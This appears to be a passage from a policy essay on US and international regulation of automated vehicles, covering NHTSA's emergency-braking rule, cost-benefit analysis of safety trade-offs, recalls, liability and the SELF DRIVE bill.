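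On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the compliance date to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes its administrator, Jonathan Morrison: "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." In early tests, 2025 models still could not reliably avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so the rule's substance is open to change again, as well as its date.

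Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of those systems came from a voluntary agreement that covered low speeds, and NHTSA found that the great majority of deaths happen above 25 mph. Still, the agency estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. If no carmaker complied early, a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths.

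### What the law demands of a standard

A 1966 law requires each federal vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. "Practicable" means that manufacturers can meet the standard with available technology at a reasonable cost. "Objective" means that two laboratories testing the same car should reach the same result. NHTSA therefore could not have written a rule that simply told carmakers to protect pedestrians as a careful driver would.

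Courts have enforced the last requirement. In 1972, when Chrysler challenged a rule on airbags and similar restraints, a federal appeals court sent part of the rule back because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. Objectivity is especially important because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished, Morrison said he wanted standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. In Europe, an authority approves the vehicle before sale, so its inspectors can use more judgement.

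The result is a strong preference for track tests with every condition specified. FMVSS 127 fixes the road's grip and slope, the wind, the temperature and the height of the sun, and it excludes rain and fog. This makes the results repeatable but leaves gaps. The daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and the dark tests no more than 0.2 lux, while a lit street at dusk might have 10 or 20. The tests therefore don't cover the person in the dark coat at the kerb in that light. A car that copes with both extremes would probably cope with dusk too, but the standard doesn't require manufacturers to show this.

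The choice of scenes also affects who gets protection. The pedestrian tests use an adult mannequin and a child mannequin, neither in a wheelchair. The child mannequin appears only in daylight, although the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed far more children than adults. Many members of the public who commented on the draft rule named children, people with dark skin and people using wheelchairs as particularly vulnerable.

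### Tests of driving competence

NHTSA (2020) argued that it was too early to set a standard for automated driving systems. A premature standard might measure the wrong thing, give the public a false sense of security and hold back better designs. NHTSA also had no commercial product to test, but that reason is much weaker now that robotaxis carry passengers in a dozen or more cities.

In July 2026 the Department of Transportation added a rule on automated driving to its agenda. Under the plan, quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things an automated system must be able to do on the road. It would then devise objective, practicable and repeatable tests for each, along with measures to predict and track the cars' safety. Morrison wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends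 in January 2029, which in practice means during 2028.

That looks optimistic. The emergency-braking rule took about two and a half years from Congress's order to the final text, and NHTSA had been testing such systems since 2010. The competency rule has about the same amount of time, but it covers a much wider subject and has no test procedures yet. Sidley also doubts that the agency will finish it under this administration. Another obstacle is a January 2025 presidential order that requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for every new one and to offset the new rule's costs. NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, the voluntary programme that would have given it independent assessments to learn from.

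A competency test could still capture a trade-off well if its trials came in pairs. For the figure at the kerb, testers might run one trial in which a mannequin steps out when the car is 12 metres away, and the car must not touch it. In the other trial, the mannequin stays where it is, and the car must pass without dropping below 15 mph. The car has no way to detect beforehand which trial it is in.

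A car with a latency of 151 milliseconds can brake hard from 25 mph and stop in 10.6 metres, so it could pass the first trial without slowing down beforehand. A car with a latency of 717 milliseconds would need 17 metres. To pass, it would have to approach at 20 mph or less, and its passengers would lose a little time because of its slow computer. If the mannequin stepped out at 8 metres instead of 12, even the quicker car would have to slow to about 21 mph. Officials would balance pedestrians' safety against passengers' time by choosing that distance and the 15 mph figure, without needing to know anything about the software.

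### The price of a life and of a minute

A US agency choosing between 8 metres and 12 would normally use cost-benefit analysis, which converts a rule's effects into dollars and adds them up. It counts each death at the value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020 dollars in NHTSA's braking rule. This is a price for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average.

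The braking rule's benefits far exceed its cost. At that value per life, 362 lives are worth about $4.2 billion, and avoided injuries account for most of the rest. NHTSA put the total at $7.6 billion, discounting future benefits by 3 per cent a year, or $6.2 billion at 7 per cent. The rule costs $354 million a year, or about $22 a car if Americans buy 16 million. The agency estimates that this comes to $550,000 to $680,000 for each life saved, after converting injuries into equivalent lives.

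The $354 million covers only software and hardware, so it leaves out the cost of needless braking. Including that cost probably wouldn't change the conclusion. At $11.6 million a life, false alarms would have to cause about 500 deaths a year to cancel the lower estimate of the net benefit. The omission would matter much more in a comparison of two braking thresholds, because they would differ mainly in their false alarms.

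The Department of Transportation also puts a price on travel time, usually valuing an hour of personal travel at half the median household's hourly income. With a median income of about $80,000 and 2,080 working hours a year, that is roughly $19. The invented rule that slows robotaxis beside people at the kerb delayed passengers by about 500 hours a week in total, or around $490,000 a year. At these prices, the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented one death every 23 years, even without counting injuries. Drivers stuck behind the robotaxis would add to the cost, but they would have to lose many times as much time as the passengers before the rule stopped being worthwhile. Some economists would object that nobody notices three and a half seconds, in which case the cost is lower.

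### Whose dollars count?

Cost-benefit analysis finds the option with the largest total gain, and a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. A rule can pass even if the winners never compensate the losers. In the invented city where total injuries fell from 100 to 55 while pedestrian injuries rose from 20 to 25, an analyst who gave every injury the same dollar value would approve the change. The total would include the extra pedestrian injuries but not show them separately.

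In November 2023 the White House budget office revised its guidance on these analyses, known as Circular A-4, and allowed agencies to use distributional weights. The idea is that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The guidance suggested this weight for a group:

weight = (median income / group's income)^1.4

Suppose a city is considering a rule that makes robotaxis slow down beside busy pavements. At standard prices, passengers would lose time worth $1 million a year and pedestrians would gain safety worth $0.8 million. Passengers have an average household income of $120,000, and pedestrians there have an average income of $40,000. With a median income of $80,000, the passengers' weight is 0.57 and the pedestrians' is 2.64.

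| Method | Passengers lose | Pedestrians gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prices, no weights | $1.00m | $0.80m | Reject |
| Standard prices, weighted | $0.57m | $2.11m | Adopt |
| Each group's own prices, weighted | $0.85m | $1.06m | Adopt, narrowly |

The last row corrects a mistake in the row above it, which applies the weights to the standard prices and so favours the pedestrians twice. The standard prices are the same for everyone, so they already value the passengers' time at less than these richer people would pay to save it, and the pedestrians' safety at more than these poorer people can afford to pay for it. If both amounts rise in proportion to income, the passengers value their loss at $1.5 million and the pedestrians value their gain at $0.4 million. The last row applies the weights to these figures instead.

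This also means that a uniform price is already a mild form of weighting. If the exponent in the formula were 1 instead of 1.4, the weighted figures in the last row would be exactly $1 million and $0.8 million, the same as with no weights. The usual sum therefore takes some account of equity, because it values a poor person's life as much as a rich person's.

The city's decision depends on the exponent, a value judgement that economists dispute. Critics of weights argue that officials could pick whatever exponent gives the answer they want, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people than traffic rules. The second argument holds only if governments actually compensate the people who lose, and nobody has proposed that for pedestrians near robotaxi routes.

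The experiment ended in January 2025, when the presidential order that introduced the ten-for-one requirement revoked the 2023 guidance and brought back the 2003 version. Agencies should still describe separately who gains and who loses, but they have no recommended way to factor this into the total. Income-based weights would have missed some of the most important differences anyway. Children and adults in the same household have the same income, so the formula would give them equal weight even if the software detected one far better than the other. A table of risks for each group would show that gap.

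### Fixed settings or required results

A rule can fix an engineer's setting, or it can require a result and let engineers choose the settings. UN Regulation 157 does both. Its cut-in condition requires a result, since any combination of sensors, computer and brakes is acceptable if the car avoids the crash. Its minimum following distance is a fixed setting. At 60 km/h, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the one in front.

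Under the minimum-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared could follow at about 10 metres at that speed, even if the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A lane of such cars would carry about 3,900 an hour, compared with about 1,900 at the fixed gap of 27 metres. If the engineers' confidence in the brakes is justified, the fixed gap wastes about half the lane's capacity, but if the tyres are worn or the road is wet, the extra distance may prevent a crash. Anyone with a radar gun and a stopwatch can check the fixed gap, whereas checking the formula requires knowing what the engineers assumed.

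Fixed settings become outdated as technology improves, and regulators are slow to revise them. UNECE took a little over two years to raise the speed cap for lane keeping, and the braking standard may take ten years from Congress's order to full effect. A latency limit set for driving software in 2021 would by now be either far too lax or an obstacle to larger models. Latency would also have been the wrong thing to regulate, because a company with a slow computer can compensate by making its cars drive more slowly.

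Requiring a result also has a weakness, because engineers will aim at the result that is tested. A limit on collisions without an equally strict limit on false alarms, as in FMVSS 127, settles only half of the trade-off. A broad goal, such as driving like a competent and careful person, covers both halves but leaves each company to decide what the goal means.

Rules for braking, slowing and following seem better written as pairs of required results, because testers can repeat the tests cheaply and see both kinds of error on a track. A fixed instruction suits rare events in which the right behaviour hardly depends on the technology. For example, a rule could require a car that has hit a pedestrian to stay put until it has evidence that nobody is near its wheels. Such crashes are too rare for any company to tune a threshold from experience, and a better computer would not change the instruction.

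## Who should strike the balance, and before or after harm?

A rule that makes a car stop for someone who steps out 12 metres ahead also determines how much time its passengers lose. Company engineers currently make most of these trade-offs. Governments could make more of them, either before a car reaches the road (ex ante) or after it has hurt someone or shown a defect (ex post).

### Left turns

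In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2020) uses the example of an unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic. A single turn carries very little risk, but a company that programs thousands of cars is in effect choosing how many injuries these turns will cause. Its cars could avoid them by driving round the block, which is safer but slower.

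Suppose a service gives half a million rides a week with two such turns in each, and one turn in a million injures somebody. The turns would injure about 52 people a year. If each detour took 30 seconds, passengers would lose about 8,300 hours for every injury prevented, worth about $158,000 at $19 an hour. Using the value of life in NHTSA's braking rule, the Department of Transportation would count a minor injury at about $35,000 and a moderate one at about $545,000. So under its usual method, the department would favour left turns if the injuries were minor and detours if they were moderate. The detour also takes the car past more pedestrian crossings, so some of the risk would move from drivers to people on foot.

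Himmelreich doubts that moral theory can settle the matter. A utilitarian would probably allow the turns if quick trips make people happier, but philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism is correct. Even a correct theory should not simply be imposed, because people value the freedom to act on their own beliefs and make some mistakes.

He also doubts that surveys can settle it. A car that copied how people drive could copy their prejudices about whom to stop for. A survey can measure how much people disagree but does little to help resolve it. Many people would also like their own car to protect them at other people's expense.

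Himmelreich concludes that the choice is political because people reasonably disagree, want some control over their own lives, and care about who decides. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, he argues, a private company might still have no authority to regulate it. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could find the best policy on left turns and still lack the right to impose it on oncoming drivers. He suggests involving the public through government regulation, consultation with affected groups or organised public deliberation.

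He would also let passengers choose some settings. This works well when the passenger bears the consequences, for instance by asking for a route without left turns. But a passenger who asks the car to accept smaller gaps in traffic puts oncoming motorcyclists at risk. Passengers could reasonably choose more caution than a public standard requires, but they should not be able to choose less.

No government could consult the public on every threshold, but it could on a few results, such as the distance at which a car must stop for someone stepping into the road. Consultation also tends to attract organised groups, and nobody is paid to comment on behalf of pedestrians. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments on Zoox's request to run a commercial service with cars that have no manual controls, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Many industry and disability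 groups supported the request, while unions and some individuals criticised it.

### Drug approval and car recalls

Cooper and Levy compare NHTSA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company usually has to complete several phases of clinical trials and submit the data before it can sell a new drug. A carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA itself has to gather the evidence for a recall after a problem appears.

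They think both agencies face the same trade-off as the car. A regulator that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes, but people may suffer while it waits. In 2020, for example, the World Health Organization wanted proof that COVID-19 antibodies gave immunity before anyone approved antibody tests, and some doctors objected that waiting was itself a harmful decision. Critics also accused the FDA of taking too long over COVID vaccines for children.

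The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, while a company may update driving software many times a year, so a single approval quickly goes out of date. But pedestrians don't consent to the risk from robotaxis as patients consent to taking a drug, which strengthens the case for some check before the vehicles are deployed.

Whatever the system of regulation, the damage from a bad design depends on three quantities:

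extra injury crashes = miles driven per day × excess crash rate × days until someone acts

If a new system were twice as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause an extra 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover a million miles in 100 days and cause about four extra crashes. By then, the total would have a roughly even chance of being high enough to show that something is wrong. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would cause about 45 extra crashes in a month. If a correction took four months, which is at the quick end for a federal investigation, the larger fleet would cause about 180 extra crashes in that time.

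Delay can also cause harm. If the 100 cars were as safe as Waymo's and replaced human driving mile for mile, keeping them off the road for a year would mean about 11 more injury crashes. If they were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, it would mean one or two more. A regulator who thought the new system equally likely to be good or bad should therefore allow a small trial if "good" means as safe as Waymo's cars, but not if it means 10 per cent safer than human drivers. In both cases, starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the regulator is wrong.

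### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments do more of the checking beforehand.

| | Who decides before launch | Main test | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The manufacturer, unless the car lacks equipment that a standard requires | Vehicle standards with no general rules on how software drives | Investigations and recalls |
| California | State agencies, through permits | The company's evidence and testing record | Restricting or suspending permits |
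| Great Britain | The transport secretary | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Fines and suspension |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Tests, documents and audits of the company | Recalls and withdrawal of approval |
| China | The industry ministry for the vehicle, and cities for many services | Ministry review, with a mandatory standard from July 2027 | Recalls and suspension |

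Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, consult companies, road users and safety groups about it, and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that make roads safer overall. A company must also answer for how each authorised vehicle drives.

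This comes closer to Himmelreich's idea of legitimate authority than anything in US federal law, but it is unfinished. The government gathered evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, it can issue permits for passenger pilots if the local taxi licensing authority consents. "Careful and competent" will remain vague until officials say how they will test for it.

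In the European Union, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Other member states normally accept its approval, though they can still decide where fully automated vehicles may operate. The rules for these vehicles, adopted in 2022, limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. The cap reduces the total miles that cars with a faulty system can drive before anyone notices the fault, but it also makes each car more expensive, because the company has to spread its development and approval costs over fewer vehicles.

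China combines national approval with local trials. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 car models, each for particular roads in one city. Robotaxi companies such as Baidu have operated under city permits. The country's new mandatory standard will add a common test for new vehicle types.

### What recalls can correct

A recall works well for a clear software fault because a company can correct every car within days. NHTSA's reporting order has made faults easier to find. Before 2021, the agency often learned of crashes involving automated systems from the news or the police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Companies reported 517 alleged AV crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contact with companies about reported crashes contributed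 to seven investigations and seven recalls, some of which may have concerned driver-assistance systems.

Recalls also depend on someone finding a defect, and a poor trade-off is hard to describe as one. A car that turns left through fairly small gaps in traffic may be working as its engineers intended. NHTSA would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, with no public standard for how large the gap should be. Cooper and Levy add that the agency needs to distinguish a rare failure within an acceptable margin of error from a systematic one, which is difficult without knowing what margin the company chose.

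NHTSA can't use a recall to bring robotaxis to a poor district or to compensate someone who has already been hurt.

A company can also hide a fault. Cooper and Levy argue for stronger checks before sale, citing General Motors, which concealed a defective ignition switch for ten years while it caused at least 124 deaths. But an approval authority relying on the company's documents might have missed the defect too, so approval would need independent testing or a serious penalty for withholding evidence.

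### Who can afford to sue?

Lawsuits can compensate injured people, but in the United States the person suing usually has to show that the car was defective or that the company was careless. Cooper and Levy expect this to require experts from several fields, which would be very expensive if each crash needed a new set. If a victim could recover $60,000 for a broken wrist but the expert evidence would cost $100,000, few lawyers would take the case, even if the victim was certain to win.

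This also weakens the pressure on engineers to choose well. In the earlier braking example, where hitting a pedestrian was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the right threshold for braking was about 0.1 per cent. If only one victim in ten recovered the full cost of the harm, a company that counted only its own costs would treat hitting a pedestrian as 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and its threshold would rise to about 1 per cent. The company would still bear most of the cost of needless stops, because annoyed passengers would leave the service.

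Mark Fagan, who leads an autonomous vehicle policy programme at Harvard, is more optimistic in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*. He argues that Level 4 cars make liability simpler, because there is no driver to share the blame and the car's sensors provide a factual record. He is probably right that it will be easier to tell who is responsible. But a lawyer may still need an expert to show that the software should have braked earlier, and the company holds the recordings. Cruise's false report is a reason not to rely on companies to hand them over voluntarily.

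Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, whom Cooper and Levy quote, suggest that many such crashes are best regarded as simply arising from the operation of a vehicle. If companies paid on that basis, victims would not have to prove an engineering failure. Britain has had a similar law for insurers since 2018. When an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This moves the cost of expert evidence to companies that can afford it.

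The European Union has instead made defects easier to prove. Under a directive that covers products sold from December 9, 2026, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

### Federal policy since 2025

The US Department of Transportation announced a new AV framework in April 2025. Its stated aims are to prioritise the safety of AVs already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and help companies deploy their vehicles commercially.

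Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing several standards for AVs with no manual controls. Because these cars have no driver or driver's side, they would no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or defrosters, and their tyre information label could go on the left side. The proposal with the largest effect on design would remove the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

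These changes look mostly harmless, since a pedal that nobody is meant to press does little for safety. But they leave open the main question of whether a car will brake when it should. Covington quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement that the brake standard does not cover whether brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". A car could meet every stopping distance in the standard and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. The agency has begun work on a separate rule about driving competence, and until that is finished it will rely on its power to investigate defects.

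In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the proposed voluntary programme of independent assessment. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety advocates had said a voluntary programme would not be enough. Both points could also have supported making the programme compulsory.

NHTSA has meanwhile made more vehicles eligible for exemptions from the existing standards. Exemptions for research and demonstrations used to be available only for imported vehicles, and the agency issued them for more than 460 imported AVs from 2016 to 2025. In 2025 it extended them to vehicles built in the United States. Companies can't charge for rides under this kind of exemption.

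Before granting a commercial exemption, NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The company must also meet one of four legal tests, such as showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA used to set permanent conditions, which suited AVs badly because their software and service areas keep changing. Under the new process, a company starts with limited permission, which the agency can widen or change as the system develops. NHTSA published interim guidance on what applicants should submit and asked for comments on it at the end of July 2026.

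This is a form of staged approval, but it applies to the wrong feature. A company whose cars have no steering wheel must satisfy NHTSA that they are safe enough and accept conditions on where they operate, while one that keeps the wheel and runs the same software needs no federal permission. If NHTSA removes the requirement for manual controls from all its standards, fewer cars will need exemptions and the agency will lose its main opportunity to review them before deployment.

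### The SELF DRIVE bill

Congress could give NHTSA a more direct role. In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. It would be the first federal law dedicated to AV safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The January draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar manufacturers from selling an AV without first developing a safety case. The safety case would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, responds to emergency vehicles and reaches a safe stop. The car would also need to give passengers a way to make it stop safely and let them out. This would partly replace the missing brake pedal, although a command to find a safe stopping place takes longer than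 pressing a pedal.

Fagan describes manufacturers as submitting safety cases, but the January draft requires them to do so only when the government asks, and it does not require approval before sale. The company would still decide whether its evidence was good enough, so the bill would keep self-certification but require more documents.

The draft would require companies to report how many miles their automated systems drive each quarter, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But this requirement would normally end after five years. Companies would also have at least 20 days to report a crash, including serious crashes that they must now report within five days.

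The bill lost its bipartisan support. The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (2026) listed only Latta as sponsor for its February 10 session. Members considered a rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), and advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against the bill, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The main disputes were over state powers and data. By mid-June the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

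A framework for driverless trucks has gone further. On May 22, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that includes it (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. A person would still have to ride in school buses and in trucks carrying certain hazardous materials. Remote drivers would need truck qualifications and would have to work in the United States. These protections for drivers' jobs and children's safety probably helped the bill win support from both parties.

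### Can Washington overrule the states?

Supporters of a national law object to making companies follow different rules in each state. Latta presented the SELF DRIVE bill as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Differing state rules are most obviously a problem for trucks, which routinely cross state lines. According to Rep. Fong's office, 35 states allow some testing or use of autonomous trucks, and others have restrictive or conflicting rules (*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*). Fong's provisions would override state laws requiring a human driver in a Level 4 or 5 truck. In August 2026, states were still writing rules for autonomous trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback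 as states write rules*).

Fagan proposes that the federal government define and certify the safety of vehicles, and that the states control how they operate on the street. He thinks states know their communities better and can learn from one another's experiments. This division is a sensible starting point, but it is hard to apply to software. For example, staying out of a lane closed by cones is a matter of both vehicle safety and how the service operates.

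The January draft would have barred states from prohibiting the manufacture or sale of an AV, "in whole or in part", if its maker had developed a safety case. It would also have stopped states from requiring companies to report the same crashes to them. It did not mention limits on where a car may drive, so California's order to keep Waymo off freeways might have remained in force. A company could still have argued in court that a permit requirement was a partial ban on selling its system. The draft would have left people free to sue under common law.

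State powers matter because states can act quickly. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving six days after its cars entered the closure on Route 101, whereas a federal investigation usually takes months. Waymo's nationwide pause afterwards shows that one state's officials can also affect people in other states, who did not elect them.

Cities have even less say. San Francisco has had some of the worst disruption, but state agencies issue the permits there. The city took its complaints to Washington after traffic jams on July 4 and the earlier problems during the power failure, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

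National rules for braking and detection make sense, because a pedestrian in Texas needs the same protection as one in California. But under the January draft, a state could lose its power to keep an AV off the market because of a document that no regulator had read. It would be safer for federal law to override state law on a subject only once a federal standard on that subject is in force. Even then, local officials could keep their powers over closures, emergencies and kerb space.

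### Speed or prior approval?

Supporters of faster deployment emphasise the lives AVs could save. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, called them "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). NHTSA has estimated that human factors contribute to 94 per cent of crashes. That figure does not show how many crashes AVs would prevent, because software also makes mistakes.

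Waymo's record is better evidence. The company drives about 200 million miles a year, which would prevent about 650 injury crashes if every mile replaced one driven by a person, or about 280 if only the miles with a passenger on board did. Regulators who stopped the service for a year would therefore probably cause hundreds of injury crashes, though nobody could identify the people who would otherwise have avoided them.

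Other supporters argue that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The draft bill's stated purpose includes "continued United States leadership in the global automotive and autonomous driving sector". This is a weak argument against prior approval, because China, the main competitor, requires government permission for its vehicles. Companies need a decision within a predictable time. A rule that left them waiting indefinitely would do far more harm than one that required good evidence.

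Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames "the industry that profits when people get injured or killed in car accidents". Lawyers have a financial interest in crashes, but companies also have one in avoiding liability for them. The SELF DRIVE bill also faced union opposition and disagreements about state powers and data, so lawyers are at most one obstacle among several. Where no regulator approves a car beforehand, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on its maker.

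Supporters of stronger prior checks worry about power as well as injuries. Cooper and Levy want rules that "shift the balance of power from manufacturers to the public". In written testimony to the House subcommittee, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said some of the bills the subcommittee was considering would improve safety, but called others "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken federal powers and remove state protections (Brooks 2026).

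Companies argue that such checks would slow innovation. Cooper and Levy counter that accountability has encouraged it, citing seat belts, airbags and stronger glass. Car companies fought some of those requirements, so the history is better evidence that rules can spread safety technology than that manufacturers welcome them. A badly designed approval process could still discourage improvements, for example by delaying an urgent correction for months.

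The case for rapid deployment is stronger for a company with a good record than for one without. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a smaller AV company in Texas, after crashes that raised doubts about how its cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane ahead. Covington reports that the agency acted after reviewing crash reports and video, when the cars were already on public roads. A driving test with a small initial fleet could have checked those skills earlier, with little burden on a company that already had them. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles could justify a much larger fleet for Waymo, but they aren't evidence that Avride's cars can change lanes safely.
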